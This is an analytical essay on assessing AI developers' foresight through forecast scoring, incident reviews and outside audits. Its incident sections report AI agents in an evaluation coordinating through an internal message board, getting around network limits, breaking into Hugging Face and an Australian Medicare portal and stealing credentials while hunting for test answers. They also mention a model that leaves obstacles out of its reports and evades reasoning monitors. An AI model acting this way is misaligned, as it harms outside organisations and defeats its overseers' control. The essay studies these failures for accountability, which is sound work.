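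Anthropic's forecast appeared to come true within eight days, but it had included no probability or date, and the company itself decided when it had come true. Anthropic based that decision on a second forecast, about future models, instead of on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this, since the threshold covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

Allowing a company to declare a threshold met in advance helps it prepare. Benchmark results reflect research that has already taken place, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. However, declaring thresholds met in advance also makes a company's forecasts much harder to score.

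Outside forecasters also had trouble with the wording. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would formally state that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, or activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. The announcement of 10 November did not settle the question, because it was about the company's overall progress and named no model. Documentation for Anthropic's newest model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold. FutureSearch will score 0.05 if the answer is yes and 0.61 if it is no, and the answer could depend on how a dispute over wording is resolved.

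A developer could avoid much of this by naming the test, the required result and an outside judge when it makes the forecast, but close calls would remain. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted August report that the acceleration was 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Forecasting the acceleration factor itself would be better, because a prediction of 1.9 would then count as nearly right, and one of 1.2 as far off, whether the true figure was slightly above or slightly below 2.

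Definitions can also change between the forecast and the result. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had altered its commitment on ASL-4, one of its stricter safety levels. The company's version history page did not highlight the change, though a document linked there discussed it. Assessors therefore need to keep the old text and judge each forecast by the definitions in force when the developer made it.

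### Dates that developers can move

A developer that has predicted no crossing this year can protect its score by postponing a training run, or the test that would reveal the crossing, until January. A responsible developer can hurt its score by acting on its own forecast. Suppose it puts the chance of a crossing within a year at 60%, concludes that its safeguards won't be ready, and pauses training. No model crosses the tier, so the developer scores 0.36. That is nine times as bad as the 0.04 scored by a complacent rival that said 20% and whose model happened to fall just short.

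A developer can account for a possible pause by making its forecast conditional on a training run. For example, it could give a 60% chance of crossing the tier if it trains a model with three times its current computing power by June. If it then cancels the training run, nobody scores the forecast. However, leaving out these forecasts makes the sample even smaller.

When a developer declares a tier or adds safeguards also depends on its caution, as well as its models' capabilities. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic once decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model before determining that they were necessary, partly to be ready before it might need them. A developer that becomes more cautious after making a forecast will seem to have underestimated its models. Assessors could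 reduce this problem by asking developers to forecast test results and their own decisions separately.

### Forecasts that stay private

Some of the most useful forecasts are confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment. According to Zinner, METR lists forecasts of metrics for future models among the things it could not share. Such forecasts are frequent and checkable, so they could build up a large sample.

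ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

This is a fair reason to keep methods secret, but it applies much less to a bare probability. A rival that reads "30% within a year" learns almost nothing about how to achieve the result, though it might learn that something is going well. A company about to sell shares may also not want to publish a number that investors could misread.

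A developer could instead seal its forecasts by running each document through a hash function, which turns a text into a short string of characters, and publishing only the string. If the developer first adds random characters to the document so that others can't guess its contents, nobody can practically recover the text from the string. When the developer releases the forecast and the random characters a year later, anyone can run them through the same function and confirm that the company hasn't changed a word.

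The developer would have to commit to publishing all of its forecasts, because publishing only some could make it look more accurate than it was. Suppose it gives a 20% probability to each of ten events, and five of them happen. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. If it publishes only its forecasts for the five events that didn't happen, its average is 0.04.

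### Risks without a tier

The Code requires timeline estimates only for risks that have tiers, so an unknown risk gets no estimate. A developer could predict its models' progress in cyberattacks perfectly and still miss a danger it had not listed.

A developer could, however, forecast whether it will need to add a new kind of risk to its list in the coming year. If it says 5% three years running and adds a new kind of risk in the third year, its average Brier score is 0.30, again worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every year. Over a longer period, such forecasts would show whether the developer knows how incomplete its list is. Scoring them would also give the developer a reason to leave new dangers off the list, so an outsider should decide whether a new kind of risk has appeared.

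## Incidents and the response to warnings

Incidents let an assessor judge a developer on what actually went wrong, including dangers that no forecast question or risk tier covered. One incident is poor evidence of how often a company will have another, but it leaves a dated record of decisions, each of which the assessor can compare with what the company knew at the time.

After an incident, an assessor would check whether the hazard was on the developer's list, whether there were precursors (smaller earlier events that could have served as warnings), and how many days the company took to detect the harm, disclose it and act. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are documented well enough to try this kind of assessment. OpenAI published a long technical report on one, and the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the other.

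### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

People who study an accident already know how it ended, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who had learned that the British won put it at about 57%. In Fischhoff's later experiments, asking readers to answer as if they didn't know the outcome made little difference.

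Experts who review other people's work have the same problem. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

Investigators can't forget the outcome, but they can use logs and messages to reconstruct what each person knew on the day, leaving out whatever came to light later. They can also give the file to reviewers who don't know the outcome. Most usefully, they can look for similar warnings that no incident followed, because an alert that looks unmistakable on its own may have been one of 300 that month.

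It also helps to ask a question that doesn't depend on how predictable the accident was. Suppose that stopping a test costs $50,000 and would prevent an accident that costs $20 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above

50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.25%

Staff who put the chance of an accident at only 1% should still have stopped the test. A reviewer can therefore accept that the accident surprised everyone and still criticize the decision to continue.

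### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure the agents' maximum hacking ability, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in.

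OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in place by late May, covers the hazard in general terms. It lists loss of control as a risk and has a section on detecting and reporting serious safety incidents. The test environment also had controls against unauthorised network traffic. But OpenAI hadn't planned for the possibility that agents working on separate tasks would start to cooperate. Britain's pandemic plans similarly did not account for spread without symptoms.

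In its July index, based on evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute advised developers to assess the risks of internal deployment before using a model broadly inside the company. This was good advice, because tests before a public release can't prevent harm from a model that is never released. But OpenAI's agents attacked during an assessment, so a developer that follows the advice also has to consider what could go wrong while assessing a model.

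There were plenty of precursors. The table sets the main events beside what people at OpenAI did about them at the time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave a file in an internal software service | Apparently none |
| 12 May | An agent posts a message there for other agents | Apparently none |
| 26 May | Agents get around limits on internet access | An internal team sees some of this, and some of the messages |
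| 18 June | An agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | None until a review in August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the software service | They take it offline and make repairs |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
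| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |

The table makes it easy to see an attack coming, but nobody at OpenAI had the table at the time. The company pieced much of it together afterwards. Even one of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence about being surprised by parts of what happened, which is a reason not to call the attack obvious.

The decision of 27 June still looks bad after allowing for this. The on-call staff could not have known about the Hugging Face breach, which was two weeks away, but they knew that agents in a hacking test, with safeguards reduced, were leaving each other messages and using an internal service to move through OpenAI's network. Some probing is normal in such a test, and an assessor would want to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. But the staff had already confirmed that this activity was real, and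 stopping would have meant losing one evaluation run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

Staff reacted faster on 5 July. They took the service offline the same day, closed the routes they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again by another route. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Some OpenAI employees had noticed the danger, but that knowledge had not reached the people who decided what to repair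 and when to restart.

Someone could also have analysed why the agents kept doing this. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on online files it couldn't open had tried to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, the first message on the board was a request for a file missing from another agent's task. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. After the attack, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Someone could have counted the unsolved tasks before the attack, though the reason to do so may have become clear only afterwards.

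OpenAI discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected agents interfering with OpenAI's internal systems, activity unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

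OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident. OpenAI improved its ability to recognise this behaviour by studying this case, and a detector usually does well on the event used to improve it.

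Almost everything known about the precursors comes from OpenAI. The company had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing decision, so its account of 27 June is more credible than a flattering one would be. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents behaved, based on the investigators' six days of work at OpenAI's premises. But Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. That period starts on the day the evaluations resumed, so it excludes the staff's decisions on 27 June and 5 July. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, which is probably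 the only way to learn why the on-call team let the run continue.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running in an internal test without the usual safeguards of a public model. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

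OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. (Most reports give 84 days because they date the breach to 18 June, but it was already 19 June in Australia.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, so the company took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

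The 54 days reflect a gap in monitoring, but OpenAI closed the gap itself by looking for old incidents that nobody had complained about. The next 29 days are harder to justify because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but an early warning would have let the portal's owners check too. The breach was outside the EU and probably too minor to count as serious under the EU's Code of Practice, but 29 days is still much longer than the Code's five-day limit.

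The message then went to a public mailbox for cybersecurity tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the breach itself either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. An assessor who attributed all 97 days between the breach and the public announcement to OpenAI would be including two weeks for which the Australian government was responsible.

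| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Start of breach until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | At most 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Start of breach until anyone disclosed it publicly | 5 days | 97 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and announced it, which put OpenAI under pressure to explain any part it had played. Nobody in Australia was asking about Medicare, so the company had no outside pressure to hurry. The slower Medicare case is therefore the better test of a company's own habits.

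The Medicare breach was also a precursor to the attack on Hugging Face 23 days later. In both cases, an agent that couldn't get what it needed by permitted means targeted an outside organisation's systems. If OpenAI had discovered the breach within a week, its on-call staff would have known on 27 June that one of the company's agents had already broken into a government website. They would have found it much harder to dismiss the alert about probing inside OpenAI's own network. BP had missed a similar opportunity with the earlier vapour releases at Texas City.

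### A tsunami estimate that changed nothing

At OpenAI, the warnings did not reach the right people or lacked a clear estimate of the danger, but in Japan a senior manager received a warning with a specific figure. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could rise to 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's defences assumed 5.7 metres, and the four reactors that TEPCO later lost control of stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. In June, the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, the manager, who worked in the nuclear division. At the end of July, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further before TEPCO committed to protective works.

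TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. After noticing the hazard and analysing it well, the company had had more than two and a half years to act. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the direct causes of the accident had all been foreseeable.

TEPCO's tsunami estimate for Fukushima relied on a government panel's view of where large earthquakes could occur, a view that some experts disputed. TEPCO's engineers thought a seawall would take about four years to build, so one begun in 2008 would not have been ready when the tsunami struck in 2011. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court decided that the government was not liable, partly because a wall designed around the estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which came from a far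 larger earthquake. That same year, a Tokyo court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. A higher court reversed this in 2025, after considering much the same evidence about what the executives should have foreseen.

But TEPCO could have waterproofed the rooms that held its backup power equipment, or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground. Either would have been much faster and far cheaper than building a seawall. Further down the coast, the operator of the Tokai No. 2 plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new estimate of the tsunami risk there. The work was not quite finished in March 2011, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept the cooling running.

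Asking for more research is hard to criticise because it is often right. An assessor can ask what the company did in the meantime, who set an end date for the study, and which result would have led to action. The same questions apply when a developer's managers respond to an alarming evaluation by ordering a better one.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a dropped pledge

OpenAI changed its decisions much more in response to harm than it had in response to the warnings. It wrote on 18 August that it had paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face attack, and that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. It also paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs on hold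 for longer. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic also stopped some work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had disclosed on 30 July that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the earliest of these incidents three to four months after it happened, so OpenAI's 84-day gap was not unusual.

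These pauses show that the companies could stop when they had to. They are weaker evidence that the companies anticipate risks, because almost any company would change something after breaking into another company.

OpenAI's behaviour in September is more informative. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In June, staff had let a single evaluation run continue after an alert that was at least as serious. By September the company was clearly readier to act on a small warning, but governments and journalists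 were also watching it closely, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change would last under less scrutiny. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified the company's fixes.

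In the clearest case of a warning changing a commercial decision, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, although nobody had reported any harm from the model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's requirements for staying within its task, getting permission for actions and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*).

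OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The first weakness resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, and the second affects the kind of monitoring that OpenAI has relied on more heavily since July. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on the cancelled model. Even so, an assessor should check what changed between a cancelled model and its replacement before giving the developer much credit for the cancellation.

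Although the companies were pausing more in practice, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to do so. Its safety policy used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

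There is a serious argument for this condition: if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will soon build the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. But the condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when every company has most reason to cut corners. The decision also now depends partly on Anthropic's estimate of its own lead, which outsiders can hardly check. In November the company announced that it had met its threshold for speeding up AI research. The old pledge would have required a pause at that point if safeguards were inadequate, but the new policy does not if a competitor is close behind.

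The pledge also covered a different situation from the summer's pauses, which lasted days or weeks while engineers repaired known weaknesses. It was for a harder case, in which a company sees a danger before any harm has happened and doesn't know how long a remedy will take. Neither company's record in 2026 includes such a case. Anthropic deserves credit for stopping some work without being bound to, but when a company has promised to stop, outsiders can hold it to that promise.

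Warnings also depend on people being willing to give them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher.

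Outsiders can't tell which side is right about the firings. But colleagues who believe the researchers may speak up less even if the researchers are wrong, and the researchers say they fear this. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety teams, repeated after a few months, would reveal more about the effect of the firings than either side's statement.

### Incidents at the highest-rated developers

Anthropic and OpenAI, which came first and second in both ratings of safety practices, have each admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. So has Meta, which placed fourth in both. It would be easy to conclude that the ratings are worthless, or even that they are upside down. That doesn't follow, because the number of incidents on a company's record depends on more than how careful it is:

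incidents on record = agent runs × incidents per run × share found and disclosed

In a hypothetical example, one developer carries out 10 million agent runs, has two incidents per million, and finds and discloses half of them, so 10 become public. Another carries out one million runs, has eight incidents per million, and discloses a tenth of them, so on average 0.8 become public. The first developer has more than 12 times as many public incidents, although its incident rate is a quarter of the second's.

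Exposure (the number of runs and how dangerous they could be) probably differs a great deal between real developers. Companies with the most capable models run more agents on harder tasks, and only a capable agent can break into a well-defended system. A developer may therefore have had no incidents only because its models are weak.

Developers also differ in how much they investigate and disclose. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that had not done such a review would have nothing to disclose. Hospital units' counts of medication errors have the same problem. If each disclosure lowered a developer's rating, its lawyers would have good reason to advise against further reviews.

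Outside testers can hold exposure constant by giving every company's agents the same tasks and counting the incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute has begun to do this. In cybersecurity trials of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, it recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%), according to UA.News. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, as in ExploitGym, so the rate for ordinary work is surely far lower. The combined figure can't be used to rank the two companies, but separate figures from enough runs could be.

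However, exposure and disclosure can't excuse every incident. If no number of incidents could count against a highly rated developer, its rating would have no connection with safety. Ratings of published documents also miss what staff do in practice. For example, OpenAI's framework had a procedure for detecting and triaging incidents, but on-call staff saw a warning and let the run continue.

The share of warnings that a company acts on is a fairer measure than its number of incidents, because running more agents produces more warnings but doesn't by itself make staff more likely to ignore them. OpenAI's new rules give assessors a way to calculate this share. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitors raise a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company could publish how many severe alerts it had each quarter, how many it judged false in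 that time, and how often staff paused the activity after the others.

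## Audits with access to internal records

Even if OpenAI published the share of severe alerts that its staff acted on, outsiders could not verify the figure. An auditor with access to the alert log could recalculate it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes giving outside experts this kind of access to AI developers' internal records, much as financial auditors see a company's books.

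Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. But they acknowledge that most evaluators in their field get no more access than ordinary users, rarely have more than a few weeks, and depend on developers' goodwill to be invited back.

### Why the company and not only its models

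An accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company that made it, because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools, and the one it offers for inspection may be the best behaved. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a perfect audit of the developer's public products would have missed that model.

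*Frontier AI Auditing* describes three other ways to make this mistake. The developer may change the product after the audit, such as by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it as part of a larger automated system. Finally, a developer may guard its public service well but poorly protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

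The proposal therefore has auditors examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. For governance, they would read decision records, release checklists, incident reports and logs of concerns that staff escalated. They would also interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams, because staff may know that the safety team can't delay a launch even if company policy allows it to.

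Auditors would also see how the company allocates its computing power. A large block of unexplained computing time may mean the company has trained a model without telling the auditors. It may also mean the company has lost track of what its staff are running, which suggests it could miss dangers too.

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, so auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, on monitored devices, and split the work so that few of them see everything. Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do.

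### What each level takes on trust

The proposal defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions, given the auditor's access and how much the auditor took on trust. A high level does not mean the company did well, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
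|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Already in use |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also governance records, compute allocation, past incidents and staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
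| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | That their monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

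*Frontier AI Auditing* calls level 1 the peak of current practice and cites METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models as one of the first examples. It describes level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as not yet feasible. The dates in the table assume heavy investment. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's premises, less than the months that level 2 requires.

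An audit below level 2 can't reveal much about a developer's foresight, because the evidence is in records and interviews that a level 1 auditor mostly doesn't get. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenues of $500 million.

Going from level 2 to level 4 would improve an assessment of foresight less than readers might expect from the table. The higher levels are mainly designed to catch companies that lie. A company that has overlooked a danger isn't lying about it, and auditors will find no record of it however much access they have. They might still notice the danger themselves, since they come from outside and have seen other companies, but that depends more on their imagination than on their access.

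The proposal's scope also limits what auditors would find. It covers four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The co-authors checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a database of AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except those that did little harm or didn't involve frontier AI. This is good evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm that have already happened, but past incidents can't show whether it covers new kinds.

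Auditors would then compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would have few standards to apply to the search for unknown risks. SaferAI's raters gave nine of the twelve published frameworks a zero for that search, so auditors would often have no company commitment to check. The co-authors also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no established precedent for assessing its internal processes.

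### How an auditor could test foresight

In a hypothetical audit, a developer keeps a risk register, a running list of the dangers its staff have raised, with several hundred entries. The auditor picks ten at random and checks each for a record of who first noticed the danger and when, a written analysis of how it could lead to harm, and a decision by someone with the power to change a product or stop a training run.

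| Where the trail ends | Entries |
|---|---|
| Someone noticed the danger, but nobody analysed it | 2 |
| Someone analysed it, but nobody decided anything | 5 |
| Someone decided, but nobody carried out the decision | 1 |
| Staff carried out the decision | 2 |

This company can analyse dangers, but the results don't reach its executives. If seven of the ten trails had ended before any analysis, the company would need risk modellers more than braver managers. A questionnaire about its processes could easily give the same score in both cases.

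If the records show that a developer stopped pursuing a concern early, the auditor should count this as a failure only if nobody recorded a reason. Most concerns on a long list deserve only a few minutes' review and a note explaining why they don't matter.

Ten entries are enough to find a common problem and too few to rule out a rare one. If a fifth of all entries stall for no good reason, the chance that a random ten will include at least one of them is

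1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If only one entry in twenty stalls, the chance of finding a stalled entry among ten falls to 40%. Even if all ten trails are complete, the true share of stalled entries could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound for a clean safety record. Thirty complete trails would lower the bound to just under 10%.

More seriously, the register lists only what somebody thought worth entering. Financial auditors trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to find made-up transactions, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to find missing ones. The auditor of an AI developer could look for missing entries in the same way, by drawing ten alerts from the monitoring system, ten worries from staff messages and ten findings from outside researchers, then checking how many reached the register.

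After an OpenAI alert on 27 June 2026, on-call staff let the hacking test continue. An auditor who drew ten of that month's alerts at random could have found out whether warnings regularly stopped with the on-call team, because most of the ten would have shown it. The sample wouldn't have needed to include the 27 June alert, which had a one-in-thirty chance of being drawn if there were 300 alerts that month.

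The company shouldn't choose the entries or have time to revise them before the audit. The auditor could name ten entries in the morning and ask for each document's full edit history by the afternoon.

Records show how a company handled dangers it had noticed. To see how it deals with one it hasn't thought of, the auditor could run a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency as new information arrives. The hazard should fit none of the company's risk tiers. Suppose that hundreds of hospitals use the company's agents to order supplies. No one attacks the system, and each agent behaves sensibly and follows its instructions, but the agents all read the same early reports of a shortage and buy at once, so smaller hospitals run out of a common anaesthetic.

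The exercise might begin with one customer's complaint. An hour later, the auditor adds a second complaint from another country, and after that provides a chart of orders only if someone asks for it. The auditor notes when anyone suggests that the complaints are connected, whether anyone estimates how many patients are at risk, and how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off the ordering. Two observers should score this separately, using criteria written beforehand. At least one exercise should involve a strange but harmless event, because otherwise a team could get full marks by shutting everything down at the first complaint.

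People take more care when an auditor is watching, so good performance in an exercise is weaker evidence than bad performance. An exercise can show whether a warning would reach the chief executive, but not whether she would give up a real launch because of it, since cancelling an imaginary product costs nothing. To judge whether she would, the auditor has to go back to the records and find a decision that cost the company money.

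### Reviewers from other nuclear plants

For more than four decades, the American nuclear industry has used outside reviewers to examine how its companies work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. Its members watch people work, read the plant's records of past problems and interview staff. INPO then grades the plant and presents its criticisms to the company's senior managers.

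The reviewers know the work, so they are hard to fool. The companies also have reasons to listen. A bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. Every company also knows that a serious accident at a rival's plant could turn the public against its own plants.

INPO's record shows that such reviews can identify a problem correctly and still not get a company to act until someone with legal power intervenes. For years INPO told the managers of Philadelphia Electric that their Peach Bottom plant was badly run, and they did little about it. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board to replace senior management, and the president and the chief executive left.

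INPO reviewers also missed the danger at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which INPO teams had been visiting for about two decades. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

AI developers would find it harder to review one another than nuclear plants do. Nuclear plants all sell the same electricity and have few secrets from each other, but a visitor from a rival AI company would learn commercially valuable information. The closest equivalent so far is an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it among the field's promising developments. Governance may be easier to review, because a retired nuclear or airline inspector could judge how a warning travels through a company without learning how it trains its models.

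INPO doesn't publish its grades. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but the public has to trust the industry's own institute. However, the companies pay for INPO jointly, and none of them can replace it with a gentler reviewer after a bad grade. Evidence from India suggests that how reviewers are chosen and paid matters a great deal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required highly polluting factories to have an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although the auditors worked under rules that appeared strict. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

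Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

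- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
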